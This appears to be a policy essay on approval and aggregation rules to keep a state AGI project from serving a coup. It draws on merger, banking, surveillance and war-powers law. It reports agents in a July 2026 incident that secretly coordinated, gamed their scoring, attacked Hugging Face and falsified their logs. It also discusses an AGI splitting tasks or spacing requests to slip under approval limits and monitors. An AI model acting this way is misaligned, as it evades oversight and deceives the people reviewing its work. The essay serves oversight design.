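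An agent could also keep its measured power flat while its real power grows. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner describes an agent that builds a machine to restrain it whenever it pursues a test goal. Its score on that goal never rises, however powerful the agent becomes at everything else. Turner proposed testing the agent on its own goal instead, but the researcher Stuart Armstrong found that the agent might still escape the penalty by building a second agent. An official could do something similar by putting money in a friend's company.

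Turner has since distanced himself from parts of this work and now describes its focus on perfectly optimal agents as misleading for AI alignment. His criticism weakens predictions about the goals real systems will have, but the problems with baselines remain.

Other researchers measure "empowerment", which is roughly how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of what agents did, so auditors could apply the same method to an AGI's logs. But empowerment measures control over a particular environment, and a high score might only mean the system is good at its job.

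### Ownership and merger thresholds

Financial law avoids much of this difficulty by counting what someone holds rather than what they gain over a period. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose the holding, according to National Law Review's *Updated Filing Deadlines for Schedules 13D and 13G* (2025). An investor who buys 1% a month crosses the line in the sixth month, even though no single purchase is large. Regulators have cut the deadline for the main disclosure form from ten calendar days to five business days (Hamlin, Guarcini and colleagues, 2023).

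The law also treats people who act together as one holder. If three funds with 2% each agree to vote together, they have 6% and must report it. JD Supra explains that regulators want to prevent allies from seeking control of a company while each stays just below the threshold. A state AGI project should likewise add up the holdings of ministries, state companies and private firms that act on the same leader's instructions.

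US merger law requires companies to give notice before large deals. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the lowest threshold at $133.9 million from February 17, 2026. The threshold applies to the total the buyer will hold as a result of the deal, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, so a company that already has $100 million of another firm's shares may have to report buying $40 million more. For holdings between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the duty applies only if the companies are also large enough. After giving notice, the parties must usually wait 30 days before completing the deal, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC increases HSR thresholds and filing fees for 2026*.

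The lowest merger threshold was originally $50 million, and regulators adjust it every year for growth in the economy. The amount of money an AGI project could gain without approval could rise in the same way. The limit on computing power would probably be better set as a share of the national total, because a fixed number of chips would soon be out of date.

Neither law requires several people to consent. One requires disclosure after the purchase, and the other lets a merger go ahead when the waiting period ends unless the government goes to court. Merger law also exempts transfers to and from federal agencies. A state project should copy the way these laws count holdings, but make any purchase above the limit wait for consent.

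### Congress's control of spending

Governments already need a second approval for most of what they buy. Under the US Constitution, nobody may draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. The default under this rule is a good one, since a president who cannot persuade Congress gets no money.

An AGI that earns money could weaken Congress's control over its funding. Federal officials must generally deposit money they receive in the Treasury, where they can't spend it without an appropriation, but Congress lets some agencies keep their fees. If an AGI project had a similar exemption and earned $50 billion a year by trading or selling services, Congress could no longer restrain it by cutting its appropriations. The exemption might still look attractive because the project would cost taxpayers nothing.

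Officials have tried to get around Congress with outside money before. In the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, members of President Reagan's staff sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. The staff needed arms dealers, secret bank accounts and a willing foreign buyer. An AGI might raise much more money while involving far fewer people who could reveal the scheme.

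A less obvious way for an agency to get around Congress is to spend the money an AGI saves it. Suppose a tax office receives $10 billion to pay its staff, and an AGI learns to do the same work for $1 billion. American agencies can often move money between activities within one appropriation, so the office might spend the other $9 billion on investigators or servers. It would become much more powerful without Congress increasing its budget.

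Some of an AGI's work would need hardly any money. Federal law already restricts agencies from accepting volunteers' labour, partly so that they can't expand beyond what Congress has funded. An AGI the government already owns isn't a volunteer, so it could do the work of thousands of extra officials without breaking that rule. A legislature could vote on a budget of computing time for each agency, as well as money. It could also require approval before an agency spends large savings on something else, and require that everything the AGI earns go to the treasury.

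### Influence without a unit

Influence can't be added up like dollars or chips. Persuasion of voters needs its own rules, but a system can also gain influence inside a government by becoming hard to refuse or replace. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes measuring human power instead of the AI's, and designing systems to increase human power. It acknowledges that such a system might manipulate beliefs, sometimes refuse to be paused, or redistribute power between people. In a state project, redistribution would matter most, because total human power could rise while the courts and the opposition lost theirs.

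Dependence is the easiest proxy to test. A project could switch the AGI off in one office for a week and measure how much work the staff can still do. If the office normally handles 50,000 benefit claims a week and manages 20,000 without the system, it depends on the AGI for 60% of its output. Approvers could require a vote before dependence passes a limit in the army, the police or the courts. But dependence doesn't always create a risk of a coup, since offices also depend on electricity. The limit should be stricter where one leader controls the system and the office has no alternative supplier.

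When an AGI cuts 100 candidates to a shortlist of three, it rejects 97 people before the minister chooses. A rule could require approval once the AGI has drawn up shortlists for more than a tenth of senior posts. But a leader might need only two appointments to gain power, such as the head of the army and the chief election official. The rule should name those posts and require approval for any use of the AGI to rank candidates for them.

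Control of information is the hardest of these to measure. The share of a minister's briefings that the AGI writes is a poor measure, because it could write all of them accurately or write only a tenth and leave out the one fact that matters. A better test is to have an independent team write its own versions of a random sample of briefings, perhaps one in twenty, from the same source material, and compare what each version omits. If the AGI's omissions repeatedly favour one official or agency, the approvers should examine its instructions before it writes any more.

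## How can a rule catch a goal split into harmless-looking tasks?

Approvers can add up a project's money and computing power and compare the totals with the level they last examined, but most tasks that officials give an AGI have no common unit for adding them up. An official who wanted to bring the courts under the president's control might ask for a study of the courts' budget, a list of judges' retirement dates, a review of court security contracts and a new system for assigning cases. An honest ministry might want any of these, and splitting the goal this way can let the official pursue it without any task triggering the need for approval.

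A test that examines each request alone can't detect a danger that comes from several requests combined. If it allows each of the four tasks when honest officials request them separately, it also allows all four when one dishonest official requests them together. A stricter test would stop more plots, but only by blocking honest requests too. An aggregation rule instead adds related actions together before testing them against a trigger.

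### Twenty tasks at 2% each

Suppose a project requires approval for any task with at least a 10% chance of serving a barred goal, such as taking control of the courts. An official submits twenty tasks, and the screener estimates a 2% chance for each, so none needs approval. If the chances were independent, the chance that at least one task serves the barred goal would be:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

That is more than three times the limit. But assuming independence makes sense only if the tasks are unrelated, and here one person planned all twenty. If every task serves the barred goal when that person has it, and none does otherwise, the chance that at least one task serves it is only 2%, the same as for a single task. The chance that all twenty do is also 2%, whereas under independence it would be practically zero. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that something is wrong, but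 greatly understates how much is wrong if the plan is real.

The 2% estimate is also too low once the screener knows about the other tasks. Suppose one official in 500 is plotting to control the courts and will request all twenty tasks, while one in ten honest officials would request any given task during the year. A plotter is then ten times as likely as an honest official to request it, so a single request raises the chance of a plot from 0.2% to about 2%. If honest officials' reasons for the different tasks are unrelated, each further task multiplies the odds by ten again. The chance is about 17% after two tasks, which is above the limit, and 67% after three.

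But the tasks might all belong to one ordinary job, such as modernising the courts. An honest official who requested one would then probably request the rest, so twenty requests would be barely stronger evidence of a plot than one, and the chance of a plot would stay near 2%. The screener can't tell from the twenty estimates alone which calculation is right. They need to know how often honest people request this combination, and whether the official's job explains it.

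### Testing the set as a single request

American secrecy rules already let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows this if the facts together reveal a connection that qualifies as secret and that no single fact reveals. For example, a navy might publish a base's fuel orders, catering contracts and repair schedule. Someone who combined them might be able to work out when a submarine will leave.

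A state AGI project could use a similar test, requiring approval for a set of tasks if a single request for their combined result would have needed it. A plan for controlling the courts would clearly need approval, so tasks that add up to such a plan would need it too. This test uses the project's existing triggers and doesn't penalise people for making many requests, since the combined result of a thousand translation tasks is still only translation.

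Before an aggregation rule can apply, someone has to notice which tasks belong together. Twenty tasks can form more than a million different combinations. The project in the earlier example completes 24 million tasks a day, which makes about 288 trillion pairs, and a plan would usually involve more than two tasks. Secrecy officials have an easier job because they often have the compiled document in front of them. The rule has to narrow the search by specifying which tasks to group.

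### What to add together

Suppose five officials in three ministries each request four of the twenty tasks about the courts, and give three different reasons for them. The size of the largest group then depends on how the project sorts the tasks.

| Tasks grouped by | Largest group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | 4 | Several officials may work for the same leader |
| Ministry | 8 | A plan may involve several ministries |
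| Declared purpose | 7 | The requesters choose what to write |
| Target | 20 | Someone must recognise that every task concerns the courts |

Grouping by target works best in this case. A plan to control the courts must include tasks that involve the courts, whoever requests them and whatever the stated reasons. But a justice ministry deals with the courts every day, so most tasks in the group would be routine. The approvers could concentrate on requests from outside the ministry and on kinds of task that rarely occur together.

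Some barred goals have no single target. For example, if an AGI helps the president's party through small changes to grants, inspections and appointments in twenty agencies, the tasks have little in common except who gains. The project should also group tasks by the people they affect, including those who benefit. Each way of grouping misses some tasks, so using all of them and examining any group that becomes suspiciously large would be safer.

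### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The count must also include work that AI agents divide among themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

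Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments that the agents gave each other. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. Together the agents did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that helped the others.

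A limit on each agent would have revealed little about what the group was doing. Agents averaged fewer than 60 messages and files each, so a typical agent would have stayed well below a limit of 100 while the group exchanged 70,000.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned exercises, so it was not a pure case of splitting. A monitor who read one agent's reasoning could often have noticed the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which dangerous goals or abilities emerge from a combination of innocuous systems that individually lack them. Monitoring each agent separately would not help then, and there might be no human planner to find.

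One solution is to attribute everything an agent does to the human instruction that started it. If an official's AGI starts a thousand helpers, the project would count all their work as the official's. This would not have been enough in July, since the agents came from separate, unrelated exercises and took assignments from each other. Grouping by target would have been more useful, because hundreds of them were trying to break into the same company.

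### How long should the count run?

Courts have faced a similar problem in police surveillance cases. Under the "mosaic theory" of the Fourth Amendment, many individually lawful observations can together amount to a search. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a note from the law firm Stevens & Lee, explains that the name refers to the way tiles that reveal little on their own make a picture together.

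The theory gained support in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012). Investigators had attached a GPS device to a car and tracked it for 28 days, which produced more than 2,000 pages of data about journeys on public streets. All nine justices agreed that this was a search but disagreed about why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device, so its reasoning wouldn't cover tracking that needs no device. Justice Alito and three colleagues relied instead on the length of the monitoring, and Justice Sotomayor accepted both reasons.

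In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's phone location records was a search. The Court reasoned in part that following someone everywhere had once been too difficult and expensive for police, so people could reasonably expect that nobody would compile a full record of their movements. An AGI removes a similar practical limit on officials, who used to need a large staff to run twenty related projects at once.

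Critics of the theory object that courts can't say where the line falls. Alito declined to set a time limit in *Jones* and wrote only that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark", as quoted in Alston & Bird's *The United States Supreme Court Rules that Certain GPS Surveillance Constitutes a Search*. *Carpenter* did not decide whether obtaining less than seven days of records is a search. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the government argued that obtaining two hours of location records was too little to count as one.

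The Court rejected that argument in June 2026 and listed some questions that a time limit would raise. If police could freely obtain six hours of records, could they ask for the morning's records and then, half an hour later, ask for the afternoon's? Would the limit double if federal and state investigators were both working on the case?

The Court avoided these questions by treating any access to the records as a search, however short the period. Stevens & Lee suggest that this may end the mosaic theory in practice, since there is little left to add up if two hours of records is enough for a search. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental". The narrower reading seems safer, because the case concerned only phone location data. A state project could follow the Court's approach for its most sensitive databases and require approval for even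 the first retrieval. If it did the same for budget studies and contract reviews, almost everything would need approval.

The line-drawing objection is also weaker against a written rule than against a court. A legislature can choose a number, as it does for speed limits, and change it later, whereas judges have to find a line in a constitution that doesn't mention one. Some people will stay just below the number, as bank customers have done with deposits, so the approvers should also be able to examine smaller groups of tasks.

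A legislature could also answer the Court's questions in advance. All agencies should share one count, so that involving a second ministry doesn't add a second allowance. The count should restart only after the approvers have examined the accumulated tasks, not automatically each month.

The count should also cover at least a full term of office, because a leader who wants to stay in power illegally may have until the end of the term to prepare. If someone spread twenty tasks evenly over four years, they would be 73 days apart, and a 90-day count would never include more than two of them. But with a long count, honest officials would also accumulate many related tasks, so the approvers would have more groups to examine.

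### Checking the purpose afterwards

An official's declared purpose is unreliable at the time of a request but becomes more useful later. For AI research, Forethought suggests allowing dual-use tasks by default, recording them, and having people carefully review the records afterwards. The reviewers would compare each task with the requester's official duties. Alternatively, a model could refuse such tasks until several people sign off, but this would make it less useful for legitimate research.

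Delayed review is especially useful for catching a split goal. When a request arrives, the screener sees only one task and its stated purpose. Three months later, a reviewer can see the whole series of tasks and find out how the results were used. Suppose an official requested the review of the courts' security contracts "to save money". If the ministry then negotiated cheaper contracts, the stated purpose was probably genuine. If it left the contracts alone but the president's political staff opened the contract review six times, the reviewer should find out why.

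But an AGI could finish all twenty tasks in an afternoon, long before anyone reviewed them. Late review is acceptable for a study that people can still ignore, but not for an action they can't undo. A project therefore also needs an automatic count that pauses the next task in a suspicious group until a person has looked at it.

Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. If the coup were split into harmless-looking tasks, this would work only if the system could see earlier tasks, including those requested by other officials. Otherwise each copy of the AGI would see only its own task, just as a screener who examines one request sees only that request.

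### Who keeps the record?

Both the count and the later review depend on an accurate record, and the July incident shows how hard that can be to get. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in more than 7% of them, according to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the investigators. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot. Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts, and some messages went through channels that the main record didn't cover.

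Reading the record was also difficult. The transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 on computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. These agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the model could have misled the investigators.

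A state project would also need AI to read its records, and that AI should come from another developer. This may be hard if the state project is far ahead of everyone else because, as Forethought points out, there would be no comparable systems to monitor its own.

The office that makes the requests should not be the only one that keeps the record, because it could delete embarrassing entries. Forethought recommends sharing logs with several trusted groups, which could include auditors, many of the project's employees and legislators from all the major parties. It also recommends keeping a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A project could send a fingerprint of each day's log to a court and the legislature, which could then detect later changes without holding the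 log itself. The fingerprint would not reveal tasks that the system never recorded.

### The record as a surveillance tool

A record detailed enough to detect splitting would be dangerous if misused. It would have to include who requested each task, whom it concerned, the stated reason and what happened to the result. At 24 million tasks a day, the project would add nearly nine billion entries a year. Anyone with access could sort them by target to get a file on every judge or journalist whom any official had asked about. A leader could also sort them by requester to see what each official was working on, including which inspectors were investigating the leader's friends.

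In *Chatrie*, the government had asked for only two hours of records, but the Supreme Court was concerned that the government could use the database to look up anyone's movements at any time, which gave it "a virtual panopticon". Similarly, a promise to search the AGI's records only for signs that a goal had been split up would still leave all the records available to a leader who broke the promise.

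The project could reduce the risk by replacing names with codes. Codes are enough to show that twenty tasks concern the same target, so a court could keep the list of names and reveal a name when a group of tasks needs examination. Codes would protect ordinary citizens better than famous people, because a task's description may make the target obvious. Any other search of the record should require approval from several people, including someone the leader can't dismiss.

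Deleting old entries would offer stronger protection against their misuse. But if the project deleted everything after a year, the approvers could never examine at once more than a quarter of a plan spread evenly over a four-year term.

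## What do the banking rules against split deposits teach?

American banks must report large cash transactions to the government, so some customers split a large deposit into several small ones to avoid a report. Congress and the Treasury have set a fixed reporting threshold, required banks to add related transactions together, made it a crime to split deposits to evade reporting, and required banks to report suspicious patterns. A state AGI project could copy much of this design, but the design relies on banks not taking orders from the customers they report.

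### Three deposits of $4,000

The Treasury set the reporting threshold for cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in a day, the bank sends the person's name, address and taxpayer number to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. Nobody has to approve the transaction, and the report doesn't delay it.

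In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add related transactions together because customers were splitting them, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, applies when a bank "has knowledge" that several transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must count transactions at all its branches together and treat night and weekend deposits as if they arrived on the next business day.

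Breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Banks must file a suspicious activity report when a customer seems to be structuring, generally if the transactions total at least $5,000.

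Suppose a customer has $12,000 in cash and deposits it in three parts of $4,000.

| When and where | Cash report? | Suspicious activity report? | Crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, three branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person | If the bank suspects evasion | If the customer meant to avoid a report |
| Saturday, Sunday and Monday, one bank | Yes, because all three count as Monday's | If the bank suspects evasion | If the customer meant to avoid a report |
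| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, one bank | No | If the bank suspects evasion | If the customer meant to avoid a report |
| One day, three different banks | No | Unlikely, since each bank sees only $4,000 | If the customer meant to avoid a report |

The aggregation rule applies whatever the depositor's motive, but only to deposits made at one bank on one day. Splitting deposits across several days or banks can still be a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the depositor did it to avoid a report. A shopkeeper who earns $4,000 a day and deposits it every evening has done nothing wrong, and a bank that knows the shop has little reason to be suspicious.

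It can also be unclear who counts as one person. FinCEN has told banks that they don't have to combine the transactions of separate companies merely because the same person owns them. A state AGI project shouldn't copy this, since uses by all its agencies need to count toward one total.

### A limit from 1972

The limit was still $10,000 in August 2026. GAO calculates that if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, the limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and there would have been at least 90% fewer cash reports. Even a $20,000 limit would have cut the number of reports by 65%.

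Members of both parties have pressed FinCEN to raise the limit. MLex reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, replied that the Treasury's leaders were discussing it, but that FinCEN left the change out of a related rule proposal. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was working on higher limits that would take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the current limit. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% thought a higher one would make it harder to fight crime.

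FinCEN has lowered the limit for reporting cash transactions near the Mexican border. Certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico that handle money transfers and similar services must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). An earlier order started at just over $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. A state AGI project could similarly lower its limits where or when the risk is greater, such as in the months before an election.

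### What the customer has to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash, but the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment that large. He then bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank, so no bank had to file a report.

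At that time the law punished only people who broke it "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. The majority reasoned that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Someone might keep deposits small for fear that a report would attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

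Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring law. Prosecutors must now prove that a person knew banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 and split up transactions to avoid the report. They don't have to prove that the person knew this was a crime, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

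The present standard seems right for officials who split a goal to avoid approval. They would have to learn the approval rules as part of their jobs, and the older standard would reward anyone who avoided asking a lawyer. Intent might also be easier to prove than in a bank, because the project would record every prompt, including any in which an official asks how to keep a job below the limit.

But an AGI might split the work without anyone asking it to. Suppose an official wants a study of the courts by Friday, and approval would take ten days. To meet the deadline, the AGI could divide the study into parts that don't need approval. The official never meant to evade the approval rule, so a law based on the official's intent would not apply. So the project should forbid the AGI to divide work in a way that avoids an approval requirement, and make it notify the approvers whenever the whole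 job would need their consent.

### Twenty-one million cash reports

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO found that, of the 167 million cash reports businesses filed from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. This is only a rough measure of use, because an investigator can read some details on the results page without opening a report, or download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them.

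Cash reports also start very few cases. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations that the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025 began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of these, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and only 9.2% with a cash report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimates that the division opened about 2,631 investigations that year. If so, about 28 began with a cash report, or one for every 760,000 cash reports.

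Anthony, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the government should abolish the system and get warrants for the records it needs. These numbers alone don't justify that conclusion, since they cover only one agency and only how cases begin. In two-thirds of the division's new investigations, the main subject had a cash report on file. GAO's survey supports Anthony's argument better, because an estimated 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

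The limit may also be useful when nobody reads the reports. Many law enforcement officials told GAO that the limit makes criminals change their behaviour in ways that banks can notice. From 2019 to 2023, banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected instances of structuring each year. An approval trigger for AGI use could help in the same way, even if the approvers rarely refused a request, because officials who tried to stay below it might leave a visible pattern.

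The reports are a burden for banks. FinCEN's estimates work out at about $3.40 per cash report, but some banks told GAO the true cost was between $10 and $81. At 21.5 million reports a year, the total would be between $73 million and $1.7 billion. House Republicans put the cost of all compliance with the Act at $59 billion, according to Orrick (2026).

An AGI project could fill in its reports automatically, so most of the work would be reading them. Combining many activities in one report can make that harder. One bank described cash reports that listed more than 750 people and businesses, and investigators complained that large combined reports may mix unrelated transactions and obscure where the money went. If a project shows approvers a group of related tasks, it should also explain why each task is in the group.

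### Seizing lawful money

The structuring law has also hurt people who had no other crime to hide. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the IRS seized $130.6 million in 649 structuring investigations through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined a sample of these investigations into split deposits. ABA Banking Journal (2017) reported that in 83% of them, the money had a lawful source and there was no sign of a tax violation, while only 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegal sources of money. The government kept $17.1 million from 231 cases in which the money had a lawful source.

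Agents had relied mainly on patterns of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing their money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, but in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanations. For example, a shop might always deposit its takings before they reach $10,000 because its insurance doesn't cover more cash than that.

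Richard Weber, the head of the IRS's criminal division, replied that the division had never violated the structuring laws, which don't distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right about what the laws covered, but that coverage seems to have been too broad for such a severe penalty.

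The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014, the month the New York Times reported on the seizures. It said it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone unless a senior official found exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015.

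Money Laundering News (2017) reported that members of both parties proposed a law in April 2017 because either agency could have reversed its policy. Congress limited the IRS in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets it seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another crime.

A state AGI project should likewise treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to pause the work and ask questions, and leave punishment to a court. Otherwise, a leader could punish honest officials for evasion. An inspector who makes many small requests about the leader's friends would produce much the same pattern as someone splitting a forbidden goal into small steps.

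### Where the comparison fails

The banking rules work best for AGI actions that can be counted. A project could limit the computing time an official uses, or the number of people whose records the official retrieves, and then add up related requests and penalize deliberate splitting. The twenty tasks about the courts can't be added up this way, so a project would have to rely on reports of suspicious patterns and on the offence of evasion, both of which require someone to recognize the plan.

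Banks must add up only the transactions they know are related, and a project should also drop this condition. GAO found that some banks record who makes every cash deposit, while three large banks don't collect this information for deposits below $10,000. A bank that doesn't ask who made a deposit may never learn that it should have filed a report. An AGI's software could identify the requester of every task automatically.

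The comparison is weakest on who does the reporting. A customer can't order a bank not to report a deposit, and FinCEN can fine a bank that fails to report. Its penalties came to more than $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. In a state AGI project, the leader who wants to split a goal may also be able to dismiss the people who would have to report it.

The banking rules let banks exempt the cash transactions of federal, state and local government bodies from reporting without filing any paperwork, so they offer no model for monitoring a government. The exemption makes sense for coins from a city's parking meters, but an AGI project would need to do the opposite and report on the government first. Its software should send the reports directly to people the leader can't dismiss, so that no subordinate has to choose between filing a report and keeping a job.

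An AGI would also be much better than a bank customer at staying under a published limit without being noticed. A customer who repeatedly deposits $9,900 is easy to spot. If officials needed approval to retrieve more than 100 people's records in a day, an AGI could retrieve 37 one day and 61 the next, spreading the requests across several officials' accounts to match each official's usual work.

Random checks would help, because dividing a plan into more parts gives auditors more chances to see one of them. If they examine 1% of the sensitive tasks below the limit, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one part of a 20-part plan and about an 87% chance for a 200-part plan. But if they would recognize only one part in ten as suspicious, their chance of catching the 200-part plan falls to about 18%.

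Keeping the limit secret would make it harder to plan around, but it would also undermine the offence of evasion, since nobody can deliberately avoid a limit they don't know about. A project could instead publish the approval limit and keep secret the patterns that lead to a closer look. The software that searches for those patterns would have to run on machines the AGI can't reach, or the AGI could learn the patterns and avoid them too.

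## Should approval cover each action or a whole programme?

Approvers have to decide how much their consent covers. Under per-action consent, they approve each action separately. A standing authorization is one approval that covers a class of future actions, such as everything an AGI does over the next year to protect a power grid.

Approving each action lets approvers look at the facts of each case, but they can't keep up with an AGI. If an AGI takes 5,000 steps an hour to defend a network and a panel spends two minutes on each step, the panel would need about a week of nonstop work to approve one hour of the AGI's actions. Approving a whole programme in advance removes that delay, but the approvers agree to actions they haven't seen, and their permission may last long after the reason for it has gone.

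### Sixty words from 2001

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed an authorization for the use of military force. Its main provision, a single sentence of 60 words, allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or people who, in the president's judgement, planned, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those responsible. The sentence names no group or country and has no end date.

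The White House's draft would also have let the president use force to prevent any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress left that part out after key legislators strongly opposed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

Presidents later gained much of the power that Congress had refused to give them. According to a Congressional Research Service memo, officials before 2014 described the law primarily as an authorization to fight al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan, although they also claimed authority to attack those groups elsewhere. Successive administrations also applied the law to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in it. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, says presidents have relied on the law for operations in more than half a dozen countries.

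The largest extension was to the Islamic State. Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that the 2001 law and a 2002 law about Iraq together became the basis for the whole campaign against the group, including hacking. The 2001 law, which was about al-Qaeda's attack, was therefore used against a rival that al-Qaeda had expelled in early 2014.

Not all of this was evasion. New groups did grow out of al-Qaeda, and Congress itself used the phrase "associated forces" in a 2011 law on detention. But the authorization had no end date, so it continued whether or not Congress still agreed with it. Congress could end it only by passing a repeal, which the president could veto. If the authorization had expired on a set date, each president would have had to ask for a new one and explain which groups it should cover.

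In 2018, Congress wrote a narrower authorization, this one for military hacking. Section 1642 of that year's defence act lets US Cyber Command disrupt an attacker abroad if the president and the secretary of defense, or their deputies, find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the American government or people.

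Nobody could plausibly stretch this list to a fifth country. But Chesney argues that the section isn't exclusive, so a president may not need to stretch it. For an operation outside its terms, the president can still claim power directly from the Constitution, as presidents did before 2018. Because a list of named targets doesn't restrain anyone who can get permission another way, a standing authorization for an AGI should be exclusive, and anything outside its terms should need a new approval.

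### Findings for covert action

Since 1974 Congress has required the president to personally approve the CIA's covert actions, which are operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president does this in a document called a finding. Chesney explains that the rule was meant to stop presidents from claiming they hadn't known about a programme. Presidents also have a reason to screen out bad operations beforehand, since they will have to answer for them, and the White House developed a review in which other agencies, such as the State Department, can object.

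Under current law, a finding must be in writing and can't approve an action after the fact. The president must generally report it to Congress's intelligence committees, and must tell them about any significant change to the programme. The committees don't have to consent, so this isn't multi-party approval.

A finding can also be very broad. Six days after the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that this left the agency to decide whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long. The document didn't mention interrogation, but the CIA later waterboarded some of its prisoners. Approvers who agree to a purpose should therefore also list the permitted methods, particularly for an AGI, which may use methods they hadn't considered.

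### Three approaches to hacking

President Obama's 2012 directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, combined the two kinds of approval. The president had to approve any cyber operation reasonably likely to cause "significant consequences", such as deaths, significant property damage or serious harm to foreign relations. For persistent attacks on the United States, agencies could follow standing procedures that the president had approved in advance, but their responses had to use the minimum action required and be unlikely to cause significant consequences. Agencies, including the State Department and the intelligence agencies, also had to coordinate most operations with one another.

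Military officials found this process slow, and John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, wrote that it was "frozen solid". In 2018 Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which allowed "well-defined authorities" to be delegated to the secretary of defense for urgent operations, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. A general on the Joint Staff told Breaking Defense in 2018 that the memorandum was not a blanket permission. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check how well defined the authorities are.

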